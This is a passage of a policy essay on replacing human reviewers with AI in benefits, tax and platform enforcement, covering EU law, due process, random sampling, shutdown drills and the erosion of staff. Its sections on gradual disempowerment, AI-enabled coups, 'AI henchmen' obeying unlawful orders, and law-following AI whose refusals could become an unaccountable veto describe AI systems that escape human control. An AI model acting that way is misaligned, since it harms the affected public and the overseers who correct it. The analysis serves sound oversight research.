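Some rules allow decisions to take effect before anyone has looked at them, as long as people supervise the system. The general duty in Article 14(4) of the AI Act seems to work this way. It requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Baum and Laux call this a switch, and contrast it with the gate in Article 22 of the GDPR, which lawyers widely read as requiring a person in the chain of decision.

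The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Under Article 14, an AI reviewer could check each case these systems handle, provided that competent people could still step in, though Article 22 of the GDPR might still require a person in each case. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can see that an agency assigned and trained somebody, but can't easily see whether that person would overrule the system when it mattered. The Article 14 duty, like the two-person check, now starts in December 2027.

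Under Article 20(6) of the DSA, platforms must decide users' complaints about moderation decisions "under the supervision" of suitably qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means. Lawyers disagree about whether this requires a person to look at every complaint.

Griffin and Stallman argue on Verfassungsblog that a person doesn't have to decide each complaint. They say the word "supervision" fits overseeing a process better than deciding individual cases. They also cite Recital 58, part of the introduction that explains the law's aims, under which platforms should have complaint systems that "are subject to human review where automated means are used". Grammatically, this phrase describes the systems, and the recital does not mention reviewing each complaint. On this reading, staff could comply by examining samples and correcting faults in the AI.

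They also argue on policy grounds against requiring people to read every complaint. YouTube removed 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who writes that even the smaller number of appeals would overload any practical workforce. Platforms would hire additional low-paid moderators, who would approve the AI's decisions without much thought. The DSA has almost no rules on these workers' pay, training or conditions, which would be strange if lawmakers had expected them to do this work.

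The opposite reading relies on the article's wording, which joins its two requirements with "and". If supervising the system were enough to stop each decision from being solely automated, the second requirement would add nothing to the first. Griffin and Stallman observe that all moderation systems are partly human, because engineers design them and people's decisions train them. If that kind of contribution counted, no decision could be solely automated, and the prohibition would never apply. Courts usually avoid interpretations that leave words without effect.

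Two comparisons support this reading. The phrase closely resembles the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, which courts apply to individual decisions. And when users report illegal content, Article 16(6) of the DSA lets platforms decide by automated means if they disclose it. The lawmakers could therefore have allowed full automation for complaints too, but they chose stricter wording. A recital can help interpret that wording but can't override it.

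The workload may also be less of an obstacle than Griffin and Stallman assume. If people spent ten minutes on each of the 165 million appeals that the Commission counted, the work would take about 3.4 million eight-hour shifts, or roughly 7,800 full-time staff over two years for all the platforms together. That is about half the number of moderators that Griffin and Stallman gave for Facebook alone. More staff would be needed if appealing were easier, and they would need to know many languages, but the largest companies in the world could afford to hire them.

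The text therefore better supports requiring a person's involvement in every complaint, though Griffin and Stallman may be right that sampling would improve moderation more. On their reading, an AI reviewer could decide complaints if qualified staff supervised it. On the stricter reading, it could gather evidence and draft an answer, but a person would have to take a real part in the decision. Either way, Article 20(4) requires platforms to handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness. A platform that simply sent the complaint back to the AI that made the original decision would struggle to meet that standard.

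Enforcement has not settled the dispute. In a written question titled *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission in January how it enforces Article 20(6), describing it as a prohibition on deciding complaints solely by automated means. Arimont cited a report by the campaign group HateAid in which complaints succeeded much less often in 2025 than a year earlier, although that alone doesn't show that AI decided them. The commitments that the Commission made binding on Meta in November reportedly concern how easily people can report posts and appeal, and don't appear to resolve who must decide the appeal.

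Article 22 of the GDPR also applies to platforms. Someone who earns a living through an Instagram account has a good argument that a permanent ban affects them significantly, much as deactivation affected Uber's drivers. For such bans, a platform would need meaningful human involvement or one of the three exceptions, even if the DSA alone would let AI decide.

### A fair chance to contest

The US Constitution has no general rule against automated decisions. It does bar the government from taking someone's property or liberty without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to be heard. This requirement applies to a state benefits agency but not to Meta or Uber, which are private companies.

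How much process the government owes depends on what is at stake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must have a hearing before an impartial decision-maker before the state ends their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it found that a hearing after payments had stopped was enough for disability benefits. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government.

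An AI reviewer could count as an additional safeguard under this test, but it could also weaken the case for a human hearing. In the earlier example, 50,000 of a million proposed sanctions were wrongful, so giving everyone a hearing would correct at most one sanction for every 20 hearings. After the AI review, 941,000 sanctions remained and 10,000 of them were wrongful, so it would take about 94 hearings to correct one. An agency could argue that the hearings were no longer worth the expense.

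That argument would be weaker if the remaining mistakes depended on facts that only the accused could supply. The AI reviewer may have removed nearly all the errors visible in the file and left those that can only be found through a conversation, such as the seizure at the departure gate. A hearing would look wasteful given the average error rate, but it might be the only check that works for those families.

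In its cases on hearings, the Supreme Court assumed that the decision-maker would be human and did not decide whether an AI could fill that role. The Michigan litigation didn't settle the question either, because the federal appeals court considered whether the agency's procedures had violated clearly established law. An AI reviewer that gave people notice, considered their evidence and explained its decision might be enough for a small fine. It would be much less likely to satisfy *Goldberg*, which requires a hearing where a welfare recipient can speak in person and question witnesses.

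American law can require an official to consider the evidence while making it hard for the accused to find out whether the official did. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though subordinates may sift and analyse it first. An AI could presumably help with that sifting. But when the dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had reached his decision.

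## Would people still hold authority over enforcement?

Courts checking whether human review was only nominal mostly ask whether an official could have changed a particular decision. But people hold authority over enforcement when they can reverse a case and also change the rule, stop the system, and run enforcement without it.

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually used all four powers over MiDAS when it switched off the automatic findings, stopped using averaged wages and had staff reopen the old cases. It could do this because it still employed people who knew how to investigate a claim.

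In a hypothetical case, a similar agency has left both decisions and reviews to AI for ten years. An appeals officer can still reverse any finding, and her decision is still legally final. But when she notices that the system misreads the wages of seasonal workers, nobody at the agency can correct the error, because the vendor controls the instructions and the contract allows one update a year. Nobody dares switch the system off, because thousands of claims arrive every day and the investigators who once handled them have left. She can clear individual workers, such as a fruit picker, but the system will keep making the same mistake with others.

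Robodebt came close to this, because when one person won an appeal against the use of averaged income, nothing changed for anyone else. But Australian ministers could have changed the rule and chose not to, whereas in the imagined agency nobody could change it.

### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over institutions as AI takes over the work those institutions depended on people to do. This could happen without any AI seizing power or anyone planning it. The argument covers the economy, culture and the state, and it can be applied to enforcement.

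1. Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, sue and complain, and partly because institutions need people's work and consent.
2. Enforcement has needed a lot of both. A government that wants to fine or cut off many people must find staff willing to do it, and enough of the public must obey without being chased.
3. AI enforcement removes most of that need, because a small office can then police a large and unwilling population.
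4. AI review removes the last employees who read individual cases and could object to them.
5. Voting, suing and complaining work less well without those employees, who tell outsiders what is going wrong and carry out the changes that outsiders demand.
6. Enforcement can therefore drift away from what people want, and they will struggle to bring it back.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have had to take citizens seriously because they depended on them, and officials seriously because officials could refuse orders. They expect that once AI does the work, other AI systems will review AI decisions, and oversight boards will survive without real control. People would "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI carried out most of the law.

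The claim that institutions need people's work fits a state better than a company. Meta never depended much on the goodwill of its contract moderators, because it could replace them by changing suppliers. It depends on users and advertisers, who can leave whether or not AI reviews the bans. Families who receive Child Benefit can't take their claim to a competitor, so they have more to lose if nobody inside the agency objects on their behalf.

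The step about review also looks weak where sign-off is already a formality. A clerk who approves a file every ten seconds will rarely object. But she might still notice that she had signed two hundred accusations against people in the same town, and she could tell a journalist.

### Officials who can refuse

Rulers who wanted to misuse enforcement have usually needed many people to cooperate. In 1972 the Nixon White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax authority, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in a safe.

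Tom Davidson and colleagues argue more generally, in their work on AI-enabled coups, that soldiers and officials who can refuse unlawful orders have limited what rulers can do, and that a ruler who replaces them with obedient AI escapes that limit. Ghiotto (2025) argues that the American military should be the final check on a president who orders a coup or the killing of a rival, because soldiers have a legal duty to disobey unlawful orders. Officials also have selfish reasons to refuse. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith's view that the threat of prosecuting subordinates is "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. That threat would not restrain an AI, because nobody can meaningfully punish one.

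In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use "AI henchmen" to mean systems that are loyal to whoever instructs them and break the law whenever that serves the person's interests. They regard a diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny, partly because a would-be dictator can't be sure who will cooperate.

Having many officials carry out enforcement can be a check on unlawful orders even if none of them is especially brave. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 200 officials, and each has only a 2% chance of refusing and reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If 200 copies of one model do the same work, they will probably all refuse or all comply, so if the model has a 2% chance of refusing, the overall chance is still about 2%. Real officials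 share a boss and a fear of losing their jobs, so their decisions aren't independent and 98% is too optimistic, but having many of them still makes a refusal more likely.

Most refusals in enforcement are less dramatic than Walters's. Michigan's staff had protected claimants without disobeying any order, because they were reluctant to find fraud. The agency's consultants wanted to change that reluctance. An agency that uses AI doesn't need to change its staff's culture, because it can write the severity it wants into the AI's instructions.

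### How the other powers slip away

People learn enforcement on routine cases. A new investigator who has worked through two hundred simple benefit files knows what a normal one looks like, so she can recognize an odd one. If AI handles the simple files, she has little to learn from, and an agency that doesn't expect to need investigators has little reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues expect investment in human skill to fall in this way. Even without dismissals, if 15% of an agency's 100 investigators leave each year and it trains no replacements, 44 remain after five years and about 20 after ten, and those who remain are out of practice.

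Dismissals have the same effect faster, as when Meta cut some moderation groups by half or more. They also break up the team around the investigator. An agency that changes its mind can advertise for new investigators immediately, but it will have no experienced supervisors to train them and nobody who remembers which employers keep bad records.

Losing the power to change the rule is harder to notice, because the text of the rule stays the same. Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Whoever writes a rule makes most of the choices in advance, while a standard leaves them to the police officer and the judge who apply it, which gives those officials more power.

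*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) traces how Facebook's hate speech policy became more and more rule-like, at least until 2025. That should have left enforcers less discretion, but language models seem to enforce the policy as if it were a standard, adapting to the context of each post. Keydar and colleagues call the result "rules by the millions", a vast network of tiny rules that nobody wrote and that ordinary oversight does not reach.

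Child Benefit rules let a family stay abroad longer in exceptional circumstances. An AI reviewer that decides thousands of such cases might come to accept a parent's illness as exceptional but not a grandparent's. Human clerks would probably disagree about grandparents, and their inconsistent decisions would lead to appeals until a tribunal settled the point. A single model might decide every case the same way, so nobody would notice that the point was unsettled. The next version of the model might then interpret "exceptional" differently, even though nobody had changed the rule.

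The agency can find out how an AI interprets a rule more easily than it can find out how a thousand clerks do. It can run the same file a hundred times overnight, changing only which relative is sick. But somebody still has to choose what to test, decide what the answer should be, and check that a new instruction produces it. If the agency has another AI do all of that, people give up the power to change the rule as well as the work of applying it.

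Stopping the system also causes more harm as the staff shrinks, even if the system does not change. Suppose it proposes 10,000 sanctions a day, and in the first year staff could decide 8,000 a day by hand. Stopping the system would leave 2,000 a day undecided. For simplicity, suppose all of those would be justified, and missing each one causes one unit of harm. Each wrongful sanction causes nine units, the weight used earlier for stopping an innocent family's benefit. If the staff made no mistakes, stopping the system would prevent more harm than it caused if more than 2,000/(9 × 10,000), or about 2.2%, of the proposed sanctions were wrongful.

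Ten years later, staff can decide only 500 a day. Stopping the system would leave 9,500 undecided, and would be justified only if the share of wrongful sanctions passed about 10.6%. In the first year, an official would have been right to stop a system with a 5% error rate. Even a firm and careful official would now be right to leave it running, because earlier decisions about staffing have made stopping the worse choice.

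### What human enforcers are worth

The argument so far makes human enforcers look better than they are. Police officers and clerks enforced apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the American South for decades, and most of them did not refuse. Michigan's examiners followed decision trees that treated silence as fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves quote a description of American prisons, which people run, as places that often seem lawless. Human enforcers also commit abuses that nobody ordered, such as taking bribes or treating Black defendants more harshly than white ones. An AI with no grudges and no need for money could be much better for the people subject to enforcement.

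This is a good reason not to rely on refusal as the main protection against abuse. Refusal usually fails as a check, but it can still stop some of the worst orders, and the possibility of it may deter a ruler from giving them. An agency that automates should therefore compare its AI with its current staff, including their prejudices, and ask separately what will replace their occasional refusals.

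Voters and courts are a more reliable protection than a clerk's conscience. After MiDAS, Michigan's legislature required human verification of fraud findings, and Australian courts approved compensation for Robodebt's victims. AI could also give elected governments more authority over enforcement. Today, a government elected to end a harsh policy has to retrain thousands of clerks, some of whom will resist. With an AI system, it might only have to change the instructions and test them.

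A government that wanted a harsher policy or meant to ignore the next election could act with the same speed. Voters and courts also need to know what is happening, and they often learn it from employees. Much of what the public knows about Cigna's batch denials came from people who had worked there, and Meta's own staff told reporters about the problems with its AI moderation. An AI system's logs may contain more than any employee remembers, but they don't become public on their own. Parliament would have to give auditors direct access to them, and the auditors would have to know what to look for.

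An agency that refuses to use AI may also lose authority, because the firms it supervises will use it. Suppose an agency has 100 inspectors who can each handle 500 cases a year. If firms run largely by AI agents commit a million violations a year, the inspectors will deal with 5% of them, and people will have no authority over the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that unassisted people will not be able to judge reliably what more capable AI systems are doing, so a government may need trusted AI to supervise private AI. These limits are probably the best reason for an agency to automate detection and much of its review, but they are a weaker reason to dismiss the people who could take over if the system failed.

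### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If officials' refusals are valuable, engineers could try to build similar refusals into the software. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which serves the people who instruct it but refuses to break the law for them. They think the case for it is strongest in government, where agencies might have to show that a system follows the law before deploying it. Earlier lawyers who considered this idea often assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes, and OpenAI and Anthropic already instruct theirs to avoid illegal activity.

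Such a system could do better than human staff. If an AI had read the legislation that led the Australian government's own lawyers to question income averaging, it might have refused to send the first Robodebt notice, and every copy of the AI would have refused at the same time. In the earlier calculation, a model with a 98% chance of refusing an unlawful order would be as good a safeguard as the 200 independent officials. Its refusal would also stop the whole scheme, whereas a single official's refusal might only have exposed it.

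Much would depend on how sure the AI had to be that an action was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues would let it take some actions that might turn out to be illegal, because a system that refused whenever the law was unclear would be of little use. The Australian government could have presented averaging as a reasonable reading of the statute, and a system that allowed for some legal doubt might have accepted that. It might well have accepted MiDAS too, since the federal appeals court found that claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

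The law may also permit things that become harmful only when AI does them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not suit systems that act much faster and at much larger scale, and that concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to them. For example, a clerk may lawfully write to a family asking them to prove where they live, and a system might also break no law by sending the same letter to six million families in an afternoon.

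If an AI refuses an order it judges unlawful, a minister can try a different model or ask the vendor for a more compliant version, which is easier than persuading thousands of clerks to break the law. The system should therefore report each refusal automatically to a court or an auditor. The court should also be able to overrule a refusal quickly. Otherwise the AI's reading of the law would become a veto over an elected government, and the company that trained the AI would have a say in how that veto worked.

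No one knows how to guarantee that the AI would refuse when it should. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods provide no strong guarantee. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a larger group, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), later called the technology "plausibly desirable", which is appropriately cautious. The technology would be a useful addition to officials who can refuse, but it is too early to treat it as a substitute for them.

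### Critics of the disempowerment thesis

Davidson worries about AI-enabled coups but is much less worried about gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing versions of it either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, or end with a few people holding most of the power. He sees no good reason why well-aligned AI would leave presidents and company bosses powerless too, since they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control and act on the answer. He also thinks that refusing to hand decisions to aligned AI that is wiser and less selfish than people could be a grave mistake. Ordinary citizens could have AI systems that represent their political interests, much as a family accused of fraud might have one that prepares its appeal.

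One of the paper's authors, apparently Kulveit, replied that formal power does not always remain real power. HM Revenue & Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, as its forerunners did in the 13th century, but back then the king had a good deal of say over customs duties and could spend the money. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. The historical objection is fair, but a long struggle over who controls the tax office would not be reassuring either.

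Another question in the reply is whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, the people nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic could turn into a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders would not foresee the first outcome and adjust the AI's goals. According to another reply, leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers, so having good advice available may not be enough.

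Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about who would lose power. A minister who can rewrite an enforcement system's instructions in an afternoon has gained power, while the clerks, the appeals officers and the public have lost it. But a family whose benefit has stopped will take little comfort from someone at the top still being in charge. Enforcement needs much the same precautions whether someone at the top holds power or no one does.

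Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the thesis leaves out resistance. Its feedback loops only make things worse, as if society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice, people interpret a new technology, organize against it and sometimes reverse its course. The history of automated enforcement supports this objection. Claimants sued over MiDAS and Robodebt, both schemes ended, and tens of thousands of people have signed a petition asking Meta for human review of its bans.

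Resistance was slow, however. MiDAS issued automatic fraud findings for nearly two years, and Robodebt ran for more than four. Both governments also still had staff who could process claims and reopen old cases. Protesters can make a minister promise to stop a system, but without such staff the minister can't keep the promise.

The same difficulty affects Davidson's most practical argument, that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond. This is true only if people remain able to respond, and in enforcement they lose that ability over time. An agency that waits for clear evidence of harm may get it in the tenth year, when it has 20 investigators left. Davidson's advice to wait is sensible for agencies that can show they can still change course.

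### Signs that authority is slipping

A fall in reversals could mean better decisions or weaker review. To tell which, an agency needs people to investigate a random sample of sanctions from scratch. Suppose it imposes 100,000 sanctions a year, of which 5% are wrongful, and reviewers reverse 2,000 of those 5,000. Three years later, it imposes the same number of sanctions but reviewers reverse only 500 wrongful ones. If the sample shows that the wrongful share has fallen to 1.25%, reviewers are still correcting 40% of wrongful sanctions. If the share is still 5%, they are correcting only 10%, and have lost most of their power to reverse cases in practice, though they still hold it formally.

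The best evidence that people have the power to stop the system is a shutdown drill. The agency switches off the AI in one region for a week and records how many cases people decide, and how accurately. The drill succeeds only if enforcement continues at a level the agency has agreed in advance to accept. Switching the system off over a quiet weekend would show that the switch works, but not that people can keep up enforcement without the AI.

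Other signs are less obvious, and most of them could have an innocent explanation.

| Power | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a case | Reversals fall but the share of wrongful sanctions does not | Fewer people appeal |
| Change the rule | Officials amend a rule and decisions on test files stay the same | The old and new rules agree on those files |
| Stop the system | The agency has never completed a shutdown drill, or keeps postponing one | The system is new and the first drill has a firm date |
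| Run enforcement without it | Fewer staff have decided a case unaided in the past year, and they make more mistakes | Staff now get harder cases, so compare them on old files |

If an appeals officer can't get an answer about seasonal workers, that is also a warning sign. Agencies should record how long it takes for a complaint like hers to change the system's decisions. If the delay grows from two weeks to a year, people are losing the power to change the rule, regardless of who owns it under the contract.

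The signs that people have lost authority will not all appear at once. Experienced investigators may leave years before anyone needs to stop the system, so an agency could fail a shutdown drill while its reversal rate still looked healthy.

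## Can people oversee the system without signing each decision?

An agency can stop requiring human sign-off on every decision without leaving review entirely to AI. Its staff can check a random sample, decide a reserved share of cases themselves, or concentrate on the most severe sanctions. The agency can also impose fewer sanctions. These measures can help people keep the power to change the rules and stop the system, but some do very little for someone who has already been wrongly sanctioned.

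### What a random sample can show

In the simplest design, staff pick sanctions at random, including those on which both AIs agreed, and decide each case themselves without seeing the AI's answer.

If staff check 300 sanctions and find none that are wrongful, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 sound sanctions in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without an error, the agency can be equally confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

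Estimating a rate takes more work than showing that it is low. To measure an error rate *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, staff need:

cases = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a rate of 3% and a margin of half a percentage point, that comes to about 4,470 cases. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about 560 eight-hour days, or a year's work for two or three people. The sample size barely depends on the number of sanctions, so a platform that imposes a hundred million needs about the same sample as an agency that imposes a million.

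Such a sample is nearly useless for small groups. If speakers of a rare language make up 0.1% of sanctioned people, only four or five of them will be among the 4,470. Even if a third of the sanctions on that group were wrongful, staff might see one or two and not notice a pattern. Stratified sampling can fix this. Staff draw a separate sample from each group, perhaps 300 cases from this one, and weight each group by its true share when they calculate the overall rate. But this works only if someone thinks to sample the group and the agency's records identify its members.

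A larger sample also can't correct the mistakes of the people who judge it. If they get 2% of cases wrong in each direction, a true error rate of 3% will look like 4.9%. Meta has had a version of this problem with the labelled samples it uses to estimate how common violating content is. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training for the labelling. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a similar explanation for an apparent rise in nudity and sexual content on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. An agency can reduce such errors by having two people judge each case separately and investigating further when they disagree.

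Meta now publishes its "enforcement precision", the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of the first half of 2026. Roughly one removal in ten is therefore wrong. Meta also points out that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all posts, though this doesn't help the people whose posts it wrongly removed. The figures cover content, not banned accounts.

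In March 2026 Meta also announced that it was starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. If the measuring AI misses the same violations as the enforcing AI, it will count them as harmless posts, and the published figure will be too low. People therefore need to judge at least part of the sample.

If 3% of a million sanctions are wrongful, 30,000 are wrongful in total, and a sample of 4,470 sanctions would find about 134 of them. The other wrongly sanctioned people get help only if staff recognize a common cause and the agency reopens every case that cause affected, as Michigan did with averaged wages. An error with an unusual cause, such as a child's seizure at a departure gate, may never come up again.

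### Reserving cases for people

In an audit, staff judge cases that the AI has already decided. Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose "prospective benchmarking", in which an agency has people decide a random share of new cases without the AI. They suggest that for some cases the US Social Security Administration could switch off the software that checks its judges' draft decisions for errors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could have investigators work without seeing a risk score.

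Because chance alone determines which cases people decide, the agency can compare the two sets of results directly. The comparison also tests for automation bias. If staff who see the AI's proposal approve 99% of sanctions, while colleagues who decide similar cases without it would impose only 90%, either the AI is finding violations that people miss or the first group has stopped checking. An agency thinking of dropping sign-off could add a third group of cases, which the AI decides alone. If those results match the ones that staff signed, sign-off is not changing the outcomes.

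Benchmarking also lets an agency that buys its AI from a contractor hold the contractor to a standard of performance without access to the technical details, and it keeps the agency's own staff in practice. That practice may require more cases than the statistics do. Twenty investigators who each decide two cases a day need about 8,800 cases a year, which is still less than 1% of a million cases.

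The agency still has to check some of the reserved cases against outside evidence, such as weekly pay records, because a difference between the AI's decisions and people's doesn't show who was right, and people who follow the same bad rule as the software, as in Michigan, will agree with its mistakes.

Engstrom and Ho also doubt that agencies will benchmark voluntarily, because they have little incentive to discover that an AI system has gone wrong and may prefer to advertise successes. They suggest that Congress or the president could require benchmarking, or that courts could treat adopting AI without it as arbitrary. Even then, only people whose cases are in the reserved group get a human decision. Everyone else benefits only if the agency learns something from the comparison before it reaches their case.

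### Looking upstream of the case

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek is the strongest advocate of supervising the system. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that the most important choices come before rulings on individual posts, when a company decides what its software looks for and which mistakes it will tolerate. Douek therefore objects to treating a platform as a huge court that rules on one post after another. An appeal against one removal does not change the earlier choices, so Douek considers giving users more and more individual rights "accountability theatre". Douek wants regulators to supervise the earlier choices instead, with proposals that include annual moderation plans, compliance reports, quality assurance and audits.

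Robodebt supports this argument. Successful appeals changed nothing for anyone else, but an auditor with the power to examine the method could have challenged all the debts at once.

Klonick (2023), replying in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system but denies that earlier scholars had overlooked this. Individual cases are parts of the system, so an approach that neglects them isn't very systematic. Klonick also doubts that plans and audits would escape the criticism that they are just for show, citing research in which factory workers who were watched more closely became better at hiding what they did. Finally, Klonick thinks it is dangerous to let a government agency police the "quality" of decisions about speech. This last objection is much weaker for benefits and taxes, where the government makes the decisions anyway.

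Klonick is right that the two approaches depend on each other. Robodebt's appeals didn't stop the scheme, but they added to the evidence against it. Appeals also bring in facts that no auditor would think to look for. On Verfassungsblog, Griffin and Stallman prefer expert review of samples to a brief look at every complaint, but they suggest a way to connect the two. When a person finds that machine learning led to a wrongful ban, that person should have the training examples that contributed to it reviewed and relabelled, so that one user's appeal protects others.

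Supervising the system can't undo harm already done. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this supervision systemic oversight and describe its aim as preventing future harm. A family that lost its benefit last month still needs somebody to reopen its case, even if the system improves next year.

### A quality programme that did not improve quality

The best evidence on sampling in practice comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over disability compensation and other benefits. Like an enforcement agency, it has to decide many individual cases under pressure, though it doesn't punish anyone. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), some 90 judges had been deciding about 50,000 cases a year.

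In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme that picked 5% of cases at random. An elite team of lawyers checked the draft decisions in those cases so that judges could correct errors before veterans received them. Ho, who co-wrote the benchmarking proposal, and three colleagues studied nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Because the selection was random, the reviewed cases should have fared better than the others if the review worked. But veterans appealed against them just as often, and the court above the Board sent them back just as often.

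Meanwhile, the Board was telling Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the team had found free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. This suggests that the team defined error much more leniently than the court did. It doesn't mean that most of the Board's decisions were wrong, because appealed decisions aren't typical and the court often objects to a poor explanation rather than to the result.

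*VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how lenient the review was. The reviewers looked only for errors that were "undebatable", and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree before they sent a judge any feedback, which the judge could ignore. The Board was sampling about 300 drafts a month, which gave a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points over a year, according to its documents. The measurement was precise, but it left out any error that was debatable. The Board had also lost some of the data, and GAO could not verify its accuracy rates for two of the four years examined.

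The Board had an incentive to report high accuracy, because it reviewed its own decisions and, according to Stanford News, the results affected its funding. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes that the Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94% accuracy. Ames, who had run the review office, concludes with Handan-Nader and colleagues in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the programme served mainly to reassure Congress. They don't think courts or managers can fix the problem alone, and recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and better internal management.

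This result also weakens the case for sign-off, because the programme had some of the Board's best lawyers take a second look at individual cases and still made no measurable difference. Reviewing a sample of enforcement decisions would probably work better if people outside the agency defined what counts as an error and the agency had to correct the errors they found. The sample should certainly be random, since random selection allowed outsiders to discover that the Board's programme wasn't working.

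### Saving people for the gravest sanctions

An agency can also divide its cases by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the agency could undo that harm. The table shows one possible scheme.

| Sanction | Who decides | When it takes effect | If no person acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden comment | AI, with AI review | At once | The sanction stands |
| Fine | AI, with AI review | After any appeal | The appeal succeeds |
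| Benefit stop, fraud finding or permanent ban | A person, after hearing from the accused | After that decision | There is no sanction |
| Emergency block on an account | AI | At once, for 48 hours | The block ends |

If 1% of a million sanctions a year were in the gravest group, having a person spend an hour on each would take about 1,250 eight-hour shifts, or six full-time staff. That is a small staff, and worth employing to hear from everyone who might lose an income or be called a fraud.

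Delaying a sanction until after an appeal has a drawback when the accused is guilty. If HMRC had paid every suspected family for one more month while it made enquiries, about 9,600 ineligible families would have received an extra month's benefit, but 13,700 eligible families would not have lost a month's benefit. HMRC could have tried to reclaim the overpayments, whereas paying an innocent family later doesn't undo a missed rent payment.

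Some sanctions can't wait for a person to sign them. The account that put a bullseye over a journalist's face needed to be blocked at once. The agency can impose such a block immediately and have it end unless a person confirms it by a deadline. That way, the accused doesn't stay blocked because the agency is late. The deadline is also risky, because if 500 emergency blocks arrive each day and staff can decide only 400, the other 100 end whether or not they were justified. People who make threats could try to overwhelm the staff. Clerks who are about to miss a deadline can also approve everything in the queue, so the agency would need to test them with planted errors.

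Sanctions are hard to sort correctly in advance. A 90-minute suspension is usually trivial, but the one imposed on No Kings was not. Small sanctions can also add up to large ones. Suppose a platform bans users after five removed posts, and one removal in ten is wrong, roughly the rate Meta reports. If the mistakes were independent, 41% of the users who reached five removals would have had at least one post wrongly removed (1 − 0.9⁵). A person who decides on the ban must therefore review all five posts, because the AI decided each as a minor case.

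This scheme does the least for people who wrongly receive a minor sanction. No person will look at a hidden comment unless it turns up in a sample or contributes to a ban. People who are fined get protection only if they know they can appeal.

### Imposing only as many sanctions as people can review

A more radical answer is to limit the number of sanctions to what the staff can properly review. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) develops this idea for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets outsiders submit far more material than before. Proper review is possible only while *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time each one needs and *C* is the reviewers' total time.

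Hiring can't keep up for long if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while the staff grows by a fixed number. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff covers only 2.6 years of growth. Naito would instead cap the hours that reviewers spend in each period. The institution would use its own records to set the cap below the workload at which reviewers start to make more mistakes. It would also plant known errors from time to time to see whether reviewers still catch them.

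The cap guarantees that no reviewer has to rush, but the queue can grow without limit unless the institution also restricts what enters it. People can then see the overload in the queue and argue about it, whereas they might never notice careless review. Naito's simulations use assumed growth rates, so they show how a cap might work but not how much any real office would gain.

One part of the idea is easier to apply to enforcement. A patent office can't control how many applications arrive, but an agency can have its AI propose fewer sanctions, though it will then miss more violations. Suppose the AI proposes 100,000 sanctions a year, 5,000 of them wrongful, and staff can review 20,000 properly. If they choose those 20,000 at random, make no mistakes and drop the rest, nobody is wrongly sanctioned, but 76,000 real violations go unpunished.

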